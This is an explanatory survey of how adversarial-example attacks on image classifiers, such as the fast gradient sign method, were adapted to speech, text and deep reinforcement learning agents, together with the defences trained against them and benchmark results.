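# How attacks designed for image classifiers were adapted to text, speech and reinforcement learning, 2017–2018

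## How attacks on image classifiers were defined by 2017

An image classifier is a program that labels what a picture shows, such as a school bus, a panda or the digit 7. Since the early 2010s, the most accurate classifiers have been neural networks, which compute labels through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. These operations depend on many numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the network's labels match the correct ones on a large collection of example pictures.

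An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has chosen or altered to make a model give a wrong output, or a particular output the attacker wants. The practice is older than neural image recognition. Spammers learned early on to add harmless words to their emails to get past trained filters. *Security Matters* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) includes this tactic in its survey of the field.

Research on attacks changed after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, slightly altered the pixel values of photographs that AlexNet, a leading network of the time, had labelled correctly. AlexNet then labelled the altered pictures, including one of a vehicle, as ostriches. The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, and the two versions looked the same to a person.

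This result led to a definition that researchers in speech, text and games later borrowed. Under this definition, an adversarial example is x + δ, where x is an ordinary image that the model classifies correctly and δ, the perturbation, is a change too small for a person to notice. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still opens with it.

### The attacker's problem

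A computer represents a picture as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with one for each pixel in a grey image and three for each pixel in a colour one. Here, x is that list and f(x) is the model's label for it. Researchers wrote the attacker's problem in two forms.

In one, the attacker looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen label t:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = t, with every entry of x + δ between 0 and 1

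The norm ‖δ‖ is a single number that measures the size of δ. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem this way, but solving it exactly is hard for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the model's loss for the label t. The loss is the number that training reduces, and it is high when the model gives the desired label a low probability. They then searched for the weighting that only just produced t. *DeepFool* (2015) instead looks for the smallest change that produces any different label, and defines the classifier's robustness at x as the size of that change.

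The other form fixes the size in advance and asks for as much damage as possible within it:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, θ the model's parameters, y the correct label and ε the norm budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) based both its attack and its defence on this version. Minimising the perturbation gives a distance for each image, while maximising the loss gives a success or failure at a fixed distance, and so an error rate over a whole test set.

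Both forms leave open how to measure size. Take a picture of three grey pixels, x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.90), and add δ = (0.03, 0, −0.04), which makes it (0.23, 0.50, 0.86). Four norms were in use:

| Norm | What it measures | Size of this δ |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many pixels changed | 2 |
| ℓ1 | the sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07 |
| ℓ2 | ordinary straight-line distance | √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 |
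| ℓ∞ | the largest single change | 0.04 |

Each norm permits a different kind of change to the image. A cap on ℓ0 lets the attacker flip a few pixels from black to white, while a cap on ℓ∞ lets them change every pixel by at most ε. Li and colleagues note that ℓ∞ is also convenient because it does not depend on the image's resolution, whereas ℓ2 distance grows as pixels are added.

### The fast gradient sign method

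The attack that other fields copied first came from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, and it is one line long:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per pixel, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Taking the sign discards the size of each entry, so every pixel moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If the gradient for the three-pixel picture were (2.1, −0.3, 0.8) and ε were 0.04, the perturbation would be (0.04, −0.04, 0.04). Training a network already involves computing gradients, so the attack takes about as much computation as one training step on one image.

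Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, to explain why such a crude step works. If δ = ε · sign(w), where w is the list of weights, then every one of the n inputs pushes the total the same way, and the total shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. No pixel value changes by more than ε however big the image is, but the shift in the output grows with n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so with m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007, a change too small to see, the output moves by more than 10.

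On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, ε = 0.007 was enough to change the label given by GoogLeNet, a much bigger network.

The explanation has held up less well than the attack. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* rests on the idea that a network behaves almost linearly between an image and its attacked version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the path in the FGSM direction crosses more bends in the network's function than a path in a random direction. FGSM still works, and stronger attacks also use the sign of the gradient. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues favoured, takes many small gradient-sign steps and projects the result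 back inside the norm budget after each one.

### What the attacker wants and knows

A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong output the attacker chose, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. Any wrong output is enough for an untargeted attack. FGSM as written above is untargeted. To target a label t, the attacker replaces y with t and decreases the loss instead of increasing it.

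A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker has to work from the model's outputs to queries or from a substitute model. A substitute can work because adversarial examples often transfer between models. Szegedy and colleagues found that images made to fool one network also fooled others, including networks trained on different data, at well above the rate for random noise. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used transfer to attack a commercial service run by MetaMind. They sent the service synthetic inputs, trained their own network on the labels it returned, and used that network's gradients to make adversarial images. The service misclassified 84.24% of them.

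Adversarial training, the main defence, generates attacks against the model during training and trains it to label the attacked inputs correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut their deeper network's error on digits perturbed with FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues described it as a game in which the attacker picks the perturbation δ to maximise the loss and the trainer picks the model parameters θ to minimise the resulting loss.

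### Three jobs for one number

In attacks on image classifiers, a single limit ε on the norm of the perturbation served three purposes. It kept the correct label unchanged, was a proxy for whether a person would notice the change, and provided a single number for comparing attacks. There was therefore little need to consider these purposes separately.

To tell whether a model got x + δ wrong, we need the correct label for x + δ, but nobody has labelled that image. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that a small change cannot alter what kind of object a picture shows, so x + δ could keep the original image's label. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same shortcut as a "heuristic labeler" that copies labels from nearby points. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call it label propagation. It lets researchers attack ten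 thousand images without asking a person to look at any of them.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) tested whether people could still recognize attacked digits. Their attack, in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, changed few pixels of each MNIST image, 32 out of 784 on average, but changed them completely. Paid online volunteers named the right digit 90% of the time when the attack had altered less than about 14% of the pixels, compared with 95.3% for untouched digits. Above that threshold, they were right 71% of the time.

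In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested the label assumption more harshly, by searching within the usual budget for changes that would make people read a different digit. At ε = 0.3 under ℓ∞, the budget for which Mądry and colleagues had designed their MNIST defence, an automated search succeeded on 21% of images and editing by hand on 26%. At ε = 0.4, they succeeded on 37% and 88%. A model that keeps its old answer on such an image meets its robustness guarantee but is wrong. This fault also appears in language models, where it is called overstability. The label assumption is therefore safe at ε = 0.007 but doubtful at the budgets common on MNIST.

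People most often discussed small changes as a way to conceal an attack. Papernot and colleagues, describing their black-box attack, say that the change must be minimal to escape human detection. Some attacks came close to meeting that standard literally. An ε of 0.007 matched the smallest brightness step that an 8-bit image file can store, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fooled an ImageNet network by altering only the last binary digit of each pixel value. But a change of 0.25 to every pixel of an MNIST digit is plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defended that budget because MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink and people can still read the digits, an argument that already depended on preserving the label rather than concealing the change.

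Norms are also a crude measure of what people see. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel, which a viewer would hardly notice but which, for most images, is a very large perturbation in any of these norms. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested several pixel norms with human subjects and found that none matched the point at which people just notice a difference. Carlini and Wagner had already acknowledged that no distance measure captures human perception perfectly and that each domain needs its own.

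Gilmer and colleagues objected that they could find no convincing example of a real attacker who needs the change to an image to be undetectable. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of subtly altering it.

The norm was most useful for comparing results. Szegedy and colleagues reported that an average distortion of 0.058 reduced one small network's accuracy to zero, while a heavily regularised linear classifier reached zero only at 0.14. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported that their networks kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, under the strongest attacks they tried. Anyone could use the same ε and try to beat those figures, and Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers that followed these rules.

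Accuracy under attack can overstate a defence's robustness if the attack is weak. By mid-2018, stronger attacks had shown that 18 proposed defences were less robust than their inventors had reported. Still, Goodfellow and colleagues had intended the norm-bounded setting as a toy problem in which evaluation would be easy, and it succeeded in that respect.

### Text models, speech recognisers and game-playing agents

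A neural network works on numbers, so a text model first splits the text into characters or words and looks up a vector for each one in a table. Each vector is often a few hundred numbers long, and training adjusts the table so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. The network then processes the vectors in order. A common design in 2017 was the recurrent network, which computes its internal state at each step from the current input and the previous state (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017, *Adversarial Examples*). A text classifier turns the result into a label, such as "positive" for a film review. A question-answering system takes a passage and a question and typically returns a stretch of the passage as its answer.

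FGSM is hard to apply to text because text is made of discrete symbols. Models represent words as vectors from a table, and FGSM can use gradients with respect to these vectors to compute a perturbation δ. But x + δ almost never matches another entry in the table, so there is no corresponding word for the attacker to type. The smallest edit an attacker can make is one character, which a reader can see. A small edit can also change the correct answer, for example by adding "not".

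A speech recogniser takes a waveform, a list of air-pressure measurements, commonly 16,000 for each second of sound. It cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames and computes features for each one, which are numbers describing the sound's energy at different pitches. A network then gives a probability, for each frame, to every letter of the alphabet, the space and, in many designs, a "blank" that stands for no new letter. A decoder uses these probabilities to pick a likely sequence of symbols, merges repeated letters, removes the blanks and outputs a sentence.

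The input to speech recognition seems well suited to image attack methods, because audio samples are numbers that can be changed by small amounts and decibels measure how loud the added noise is. The output is harder to attack because it is a sequence. An attack on an image classifier has to change only one label, for example to "ostrich", whereas an attack on a speech recogniser has to produce every character of a target sentence in the right order. The target sentence also does not determine which audio frame should correspond to which letter.

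A reinforcement learning agent learns by acting. At each time step it receives an observation from its environment, picks an action, and then receives a reward, such as points in a game, and the next observation. The Atari agents that Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* observed the last four screens of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. Each observation was therefore a list of 28,224 numbers, much like an image. The policy is the function that takes an observation and gives either an action or a probability for each action. The return is the total reward over an episode, such as one complete game.

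Two other quantities help an agent learn. The value function estimates the return an agent can expect from a given state if it follows its policy. A Q-value estimates the return from taking a particular action in that state and playing as well as possible afterwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Some agents have no separate policy network and take the action with the highest Q-value.

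With observations like these, FGSM can be applied to game screens almost unchanged. However, an agent's decisions affect its later inputs, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph gets the same next photograph it would have got anyway. If the agent moves its paddle the wrong way in Pong, it sees a different screen at every later step. The wrong move may do no harm, or it may lose the point several seconds later, so an attacker who wants to measure the harm from a perturbation has to play out the episode and look at the return.

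## Perturbing what an agent observes

FGSM raises a model's loss on the correct label, but nobody has labelled the screens of a video game with the correct moves. To attack trained Atari agents, Huang and colleagues took the label from the agent itself. If the policy gives its highest probability to "up", the attack treats "up" as the correct answer and computes the loss

L = −log π(up | x)

where π(a | x) is the probability of action a when the agent observes x. A step along the sign of the gradient then makes "up" less likely. Attackers of image classifiers had already used this shortcut when they lacked the true label. With an agent, it also assumes that the agent plays well. Pushing a bad player off its favourite move might help it.

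This loss needs probabilities, and not every agent outputs them. Two of the training algorithms in the study, TRPO and A3C, produce policies that give a probability for each action. A deep Q-network, or DQN, gives only Q-values. A tiny change to the screen almost never changes which action has the highest one, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and FGSM has no direction to follow. Huang and colleagues solved this by passing the Q-values through a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities:

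p(a) = exp(Q(a)) / Σ exp(Q(b)), summing over all actions b

A softmax turns Q-values of 2, 1 and 0.5 into probabilities of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, which shift smoothly as the pixels change. The attack used the softmax only to compute the perturbation. During play, the agent still took the action with the highest Q-value.

### What a budget of 0.001 allows

Huang and colleagues ran FGSM under three norms. In the table, g is the gradient and d is the number of values in an observation. Here d is 28,224, and each value is between 0 and 1.

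| Norm | Perturbation | Budget at ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ε · sign(g) | 0.001 for each value |
| ℓ2 | ε√d · g / ‖g‖₂ | 0.001 × 168 = 0.168 in length |
| ℓ1 | push the values with the largest gradients to 0 or 1 until the budget runs out | 0.001 × 28,224 ≈ 28 in total change |

An 8-bit image stores 256 grey levels, which are 1/255 ≈ 0.0039 apart. The ℓ∞ attack moves each value by about a quarter of that step, so rounding to the nearest level removes the perturbation. Under ℓ1, the same ε lets the attacker turn about 28 values from black to white, since each such change adds 1 to the ℓ1 norm. An observation stacks four screens, so that is seven pixels on each screen, enough to draw a false ball in Pong. Huang and colleagues show an ℓ1 attack that created a second "ball" below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball and lost the point.

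They trained agents on four games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with each of the three algorithms. For each combination, they started five training runs from different random parameters and kept at most three of the best agents. They judged an attack by how much it lowered the agent's return, averaged over ten episodes, rather than by whether it changed an action. In many cases, the ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more. DQN agents were more vulnerable than the others, especially on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Some combinations produced only one agent good enough to test, so the ranking of algorithms is less certain than the finding that the attacks lower return.

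At equal ε, the ℓ1 attack did the most damage, partly because of how the budgets were scaled. A perturbation that changes each of the d input values by at most ε has an ℓ1 size of at most εd, which is the ℓ1 budget. The ℓ1 attacker can therefore use every perturbation available to the ℓ∞ attacker, and many more.

Huang and colleagues found that the attacks also transferred between agents that had learned the same game. Perturbations computed on one agent did less damage to another than white-box attacks, which use the target's own gradients, and less still when the two agents had been trained with different algorithms. Attacks across algorithms still lowered the return significantly in most games, particularly at larger ε. With ℓ1 perturbations, they were nearly as effective as white-box attacks in most combinations.

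### Where the attacker has to be

Because of rounding, an attacker cannot deliver the ℓ∞ attack's change of 0.001 by altering the picture on a monitor or an 8-bit image on its way from a camera. The attacker has to alter the array of decimal numbers inside the agent's software, after the screen image is shrunk and rescaled and before it reaches the network. "The Faults in Our π*s" (Behzadan and Munir, 2018), a survey of security problems in deep reinforcement learning, describes this kind of attacker as a man in the middle, between the environment and the agent.

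Nobody looks at that array during play, so the change doesn't need to be imperceptible. An attacker who can modify the array could instead substitute a different screen. A norm budget of ε = 0.001 is therefore useful for measuring how sensitive a policy is, but it doesn't describe a plausible attacker.

A painted blob remains after rounding, and someone without access to the software might be able to add it. Huang and colleagues suggest that paint on a road could confuse a car's lane-following policy, although people would be able to see the paint.

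Unlike someone attacking stored photographs, the attacker also has a deadline. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, point out that the change must be in place before the agent observes the state. The attacker can predict the upcoming state, act faster than the agent samples its observations, or delay those observations. In their survey, Behzadan and Munir also include timing in the attacker's budget, capping both the number of pixels the attacker may change at each step and how often it may change a frame at all. Huang and colleagues attacked every frame, while other researchers in 2017 tried attacking only at chosen moments.

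### Which wrong action counts as damage

Unlike wrong labels in an untargeted attack, wrong actions are not all equally good for the attacker. Suppose an agent in some state has three actions with Q-values of 10, 9 and −10, and two perturbations are available (the numbers are invented):

| | Action worth 10 | Action worth 9 | Action worth −10 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 7.70 |
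| Perturbation A | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 8.15 |
| Perturbation B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.90 |

The loss that Huang and colleagues used favours A, because A reduces the top action's probability the most. Yet A leaves the agent slightly better off than it would be with no attack.

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, therefore defined an attack as a perturbation that makes the agent more likely to take the worst action, the one with the lowest Q-value. To find it, they minimise the cross-entropy between the policy and a distribution P that puts all its weight on the worst action, w:

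J = −Σ P(a) log π(a | x + δ) = −log π(w | x + δ)

Every other term vanishes because P is zero there. The logarithm is an increasing function, so minimising J is the same as maximising the probability of w. This follows almost directly from the definition, but it shows that lowering the probability of the best action is a different problem.

The attack computes the gradient of J, scales it to length one and tries random step lengths along it. For each resulting observation, it finds the action the agent would take and that action's Q-value in the true state, then keeps the observation that leads to the lowest Q-value. This gives the attacker an estimate of the harm before the agent receives the observation.

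Pattanaik and colleagues also attacked agents that do not observe images. In cart-pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and observes four numbers. In Mountain Car, it drives an underpowered car out of a valley and observes two, position and speed. These agents were vulnerable even though small changes to so few inputs cannot add up as they do across thousands of pixels. Imperceptibility has no meaning here because there is no picture to look at, and the ℓ2 limit on the perturbation amounts to a limit on sensor error.

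The gradient attack reduced returns the most. A much cruder method, which adds random noise several times and keeps the sample that leads to the lowest Q-value, came second. It still did more damage than the FGSM attack of Huang and colleagues, which suggests that choosing the right objective mattered more than having a gradient. Agents that used smooth radial basis functions instead of a deep network resisted the attacks better. Pattanaik and colleagues suggest that a deep network's piecewise linear output is more jagged, so a small change in the observation can make the agent choose a bad action.

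Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, argues that reinforcement learning has no right and wrong labels to begin with, and that an attacker should minimise the expected return. At a single step, this means minimising

Σ π(a | x + δ) · Q(x, a)

which is the last column of the table above. It needs Q-values that an attacker may not have. But if the policy's probabilities are a softmax of its Q-values, then log π(a | x) equals Q(x, a) divided by a positive constant, plus a term that is the same for every action. The attacker can replace Q with log π and work from the policy alone.

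In Wang's experiments on three Atari games, the choice of objective hardly mattered against agents with ordinary training. All three objectives severely impaired the agents' play, while random noise had little effect. The objectives differed more once agents had trained against attacks, and in Space Invaders, Wang's objective produced clearly lower returns.

### Making an agent learn the attacker's policy

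Behzadan and Munir attacked a DQN while it was still learning, with the aim of making it adopt a policy of the attacker's choosing. During training, a DQN compares its estimate for the action it just took with a target value:

y = r + γ · max Q̂(s′, a), taking the maximum over actions a

Here r is the reward, s′ the next state, γ a discount slightly below 1, and Q̂ an older copy of the network that the training procedure periodically updates. By altering s′, an attacker can change this target, and therefore what the network learns, without having to change the score.

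The attack runs as follows:

1. Before the target begins, the attacker trains a separate DQN on a different reward. In the experiment, this was the negative of the Pong score, so the resulting policy played to lose. The attacker also sets up a replica of the target with random parameters.
2. At each step of the target's training, the attacker looks up what the losing policy would do in the next state.
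3. Using the replica's gradients, the attacker computes a perturbation that gives this action the highest Q-value.
4. The target receives the altered state, and the attacker updates the replica on the same experience so that it keeps resembling the target.

This is a targeted black-box attack like those on image classifiers, except that the target label changes at every step. It relies on perturbations made for the replica also affecting the target network. Behzadan and Munir tested this on 100 stored observations from Pong and found that more than 70% of perturbations made for one network also affected a second network trained on the same experience.

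In the full attack, the target's rewards soon fell below those of an undisturbed agent and stayed there. It is less certain that the target learned the attacker's policy, because the reward curve would also show it losing at Pong if the perturbations had only stopped it from learning. The undisturbed agent was also a weak baseline, since it took about 1.5 million training steps to reach a win rate of 51% against a modest opponent.

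### Observation attacks as a decision process

These definitions of damage mostly judge one step at a time. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formulated the problem generally, over the whole episode. They extended the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process adds an adversary ν and a set B(s) of permitted false observations for each state s.

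At each step, the adversary picks an observation ν(s) from the set B(s), and the agent chooses its action as if ν(s) were the true state. The environment then applies that action to the real state s. B(s) limits the perturbation, as a norm budget would. In the experiments, it contained every observation within ε of s under the ℓ∞ norm, but it could also be the set of positions a GPS receiver might report by mistake.

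Against a fixed policy, the strongest adversary satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) · E[r + γV(s′)]

The minimum is over what the agent sees, while the reward r and next state s′ depend on the true state s and the action a. Because V appears on both sides of the equation, the adversary takes all later steps into account. It can do less damage now to steer the agent into a worse state later. Finding this adversary is a reinforcement learning problem in which the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's.

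Zhang and colleagues distinguished the true state s from the observed state ŝ, which also revealed an error in the earlier work by Pattanaik and colleagues. In tasks with continuous actions, the earlier attack followed the gradient of Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), the value the action would have if the false observation were real. It should have used Q(s, π(ŝ)), the action's value in the true state. Zhang and colleagues found that the corrected attack worked better.

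They used a small example to show how much an adversary changes what counts as a good policy. There are three states and two actions. In state 1, action 2 earns one point and leads to state 2. In state 2, action 1 earns one point and leads to state 3, and in state 3 it earns one point and leads back to state 2. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent that always makes the right choice collects 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An adversary that can report any state shows this agent state 2 when it is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in state 2 or 3. The agent then always picks the wrong action and collects 0. An agent that flips a coin ignores its observations, so it collects 50 with or without an attack.

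Without an adversary, there is always a deterministic policy that does at least as well as any other from every starting state, but with an adversary there may be no such policy, even a randomized one. In the example, always taking action 1 earns 100 from states 2 and 3 but nothing from state 1, where the coin-flipping policy earns 50. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) proves that a universally robust policy need not exist even if the agent can use everything it has observed so far, although one can still compute an approximate equilibrium for a given distribution of starting states.

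In this example, B(s) includes every state, so observations carry no reliable information and no training method could recover the full 100. A budget for an agent is reasonable only if the states it lets an attacker confuse mostly call for similar actions, a condition that replaces the label assumption from images.

### Training agents to resist

Pattanaik and colleagues retrained their agents under attack, including two that control simulated robots, Hopper and Half Cheetah. Returns improved, but the tests varied physical properties such as mass and friction and did not attack the retrained agents. Behzadan and Munir nevertheless cite these results in their survey as evidence that the retrained agents resist adversarial examples.

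Zhang and colleagues retrained agents with attacked observations added to the training data, the standard defence for image classifiers, but the agents did poorly when tested under attack. An ordinary Hopper agent scored 3,168 without an attack and 733 under the strongest one. An agent attacked on half of its training steps scored only 174 even without an attack, which meant it could barely do the task.

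Their alternative came from a theorem that bounds how much return an agent can lose to the strongest adversary. The loss is at most a constant times D, where D is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that any permitted false observation can cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, later corrected the constant to 2R/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward in absolute value. At γ = 0.99 and R = 1, this is 20,000. Returns in that case lie between −100 and 100, so the bound is informative only when D is below 0.01. The guarantee is weak, but training can tighten it by reducing D.

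Zhang and colleagues therefore added a penalty on changes in the policy's output within B(s). For a DQN, the penalty treats the agent's top action as the correct label and discourages the network from preferring a different action for any nearby observation, which makes the problem similar to image classification. They tested this on Pong with ε = 1/255, which is one grey level and so survives rounding. Under attack, an ordinary DQN went from winning 21–0 to losing 0–21. The agent trained with the penalty kept its perfect score, and they used bounds on the network's output to prove that no permitted perturbation could change any of its actions during the test games. In Road Runner, a harder game, they could certify only 47.5% of actions with the same method, although the agent's return held up under the attacks they tried.

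Hopper was harder to protect. The penalty raised the worst score from 733 to between 1,224 and 1,403, depending on how the researchers computed the penalty. Even the higher figure was less than half of what the agents scored when undisturbed.

Researchers have since proposed many other training methods, and Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested several of them much more severely in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*. They used attackers that learn, including one kind that trains a policy to choose the most harmful action and then uses targeted FGSM to find a perturbation that makes the agent take it. How well these attackers work depends heavily on their training settings, and the best settings usually differed from one defence to another. The researchers ran 2,328 attackers against each agent, while earlier studies had used roughly 30 to 200.

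The table shows returns with no attack and under the strongest attack. SA-Reg is the penalty of Zhang and colleagues. WocaR-RL, from 2022, trains an extra network to estimate the worst case. Advis, introduced in the importance-sampling paper, calculates how far an attacker could shift each action's probability, then reweights games the agent has already played to estimate its return under attack. The last row gives the best result in each task from the same researchers' constrained methods, which automatically strengthen the penalty when the estimated loss under attack exceeds a set share of the return.

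| Method | Half Cheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| SA-Reg | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |
| Best constrained method | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |

WocaR-RL's collapse looks worse than it should because the test left out the SA-Reg penalty that its users normally add. With the penalty restored, its worst return on Walker2d rises from 185 to 4,444. Results on Walker2d vary widely, with standard deviations above 1,000 for most methods. Still, an agent that scores 6,129 undisturbed and 401 under attack would have looked safe if tested only with attackers that failed to expose its weakness.

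Progress has been uneven. Half Cheetah agents can now keep about 96% of their return under the strongest attack. On Hopper, the best worst-case score in 2026 is only slightly above the 1,403 that Zhang and colleagues reported in 2020, though the newer score comes from a far harsher test. The agents that achieve it also give up around a quarter of their normal performance.

All these figures are for attacks whose perturbations are bounded in ℓ∞ norm. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that defences built on diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data, can weaken norm-bounded attacks even when the bound ε is large. Its attack uses a diffusion model to guide the changes to the agent's observations.

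## Choosing when to attack an agent and where to steer it

In Pong, the ball spends much of its time far from the agent's paddle. A wrong move then usually does no harm, because the agent has time to move back. Huang and colleagues perturbed every frame, including these. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, called this the uniform attack and argued that it makes the attacker easier to detect. They also limited the number of steps the attacker could perturb.

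For an episode of L time steps, their attacker faces this problem:

minimise R(s̄₁, …, s̄_L) over b₁, …, b_L and δ₁, …, δ_L

subject to s̄ₜ = sₜ + bₜδₜ, with each bₜ either 0 or 1, and Σ bₜ ≤ Γ

R is the agent's expected return, sₜ is the observation at step t, and δₜ is the perturbation for that step. The agent receives the perturbed observation when bₜ is 1 and the original when bₜ is 0. Γ is the maximum number of attacked steps and is much smaller than L. In the experiments, each perturbation also had to have an ℓ∞ norm below 0.007, a little less than two grey levels.

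Solving this exactly is infeasible for a real game. The switches alone have 2^L possible settings, a 302-digit number for an episode of 1,000 steps. Changing one observation can also change the agent's action and therefore every later screen, so the attacker can't find the best perturbation for step 50 without first determining what happens at steps 1 to 49.

Lin and colleagues replaced the search with a rule. They measure how strongly the agent prefers its favourite action to its least favourite one:

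c(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s), with both taken over actions a

The attacker perturbs the observation whenever c(s) reaches a threshold β. The reasoning is that a well-trained agent has a strong preference only when the choice matters. Here are two moments in Pong, with invented probabilities and β = 0.8:

| | Up | Stay | Down | c(s) | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball far away | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.05 | No |
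| Ball about to reach the paddle | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.94 | Yes |

When the rule calls for an attack, the attacker uses Carlini and Wagner's optimisation method to make the agent take its least preferred action. Lin and colleagues show a Pong game in which a perturbation at frame 25, when the ball was far away, had no effect on the reward. A perturbation at frame 84 changed the agent's move from up to down, and the agent missed the ball.

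They tried a range of values for the threshold β on Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command. The lowest attack rate that did as much damage as attacking every step was 25% on average. That figure applies to an attacker who has already found the right β for the game. For a DQN, the right threshold also depends on the scale of the rewards, because c is computed from a softmax of the Q-values. Q-values of 2, 1 and 0.5 give c = 0.49, while 20, 10 and 5 give almost 1, although both sets lead to the same action.

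### Attacking when the agent expects to score

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, independently studied attack timing, testing only an A3C agent that played Pong from 42-by-42-pixel screens. They first checked that crafted perturbations harm the agent more than random noise does. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel barely affected the agent, but noise of up to 0.05 severely degraded its play. FGSM perturbations defeated it at far lower levels, and the timing experiments used ε = 0.001.

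| When the attacker computes a perturbation | Frames perturbed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Every tenth frame, leaving the others alone | about 125 per episode | weak |
| Every tenth frame, reusing it on the next nine | all | as strong as a new perturbation for every frame |
| When the agent's value function exceeds 1.4 | about 120 per episode | strong |

Reusing old perturbations saves computation without lowering the attack rate. It also relaxes the deadline that Behzadan and Munir pointed out, because the attacker has ten frames instead of one to compute the next perturbation.

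Kos and Song computed the value function on the unperturbed frame, where a high value suggests that the agent is about to score. The attack guided by this value did much more damage than the blind schedule with nearly the same number of injections, so the difference came from their timing.

Value is an imperfect guide to when an action matters. Just after the agent has hit a winning shot, its value is high, but nothing it does can change the outcome of the point. Conversely, an agent trying to save a point may have a low value even though its next move matters a great deal. The preference function c(s) is meant to distinguish these situations, but neither team compared the two rules.

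An attack rate is also a less stable measure than a perturbation norm. A game of Pong ends when one player reaches 21 points, so an effective attack changes the length of the episode, and the same 120 injections can make up a different share of it. Lin and colleagues justified a low rate by the risk of detection, but they didn't test their attack against a detector.

Kos and Song then retrained the agent on either random noise or FGSM perturbations. After enough episodes it could withstand FGSM, including perturbations larger or smaller than those it had trained on. Training on FGSM seemed to work better than training on noise. They did not test slower optimisation attacks, which they acknowledged might still succeed. They also plotted the agent's chosen action across a slice of the possible images around one frame. The plot was a patchwork in which small changes to the image led to different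 actions. Retraining seemed to make it more fragmented, so a smoother policy did not explain the agent's resistance.

### Luring an agent to a chosen state

A timing rule determines when an attacker pushes an agent off its preferred action, but the worst outcome may lie along a path the agent already prefers. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) showed this with small grid worlds in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one, the route to the reward and the route to a penalty pass through the same cell, and both leave it to the right. An attacker who disturbs the agent in every cell makes it less likely to move right there, and so protects it from the penalty. The attacker can avoid this by not attacking in that cell. The same fix fails in a second grid, where the attacker needs the agent to take a particular wrong action and the attack produces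 a different one.

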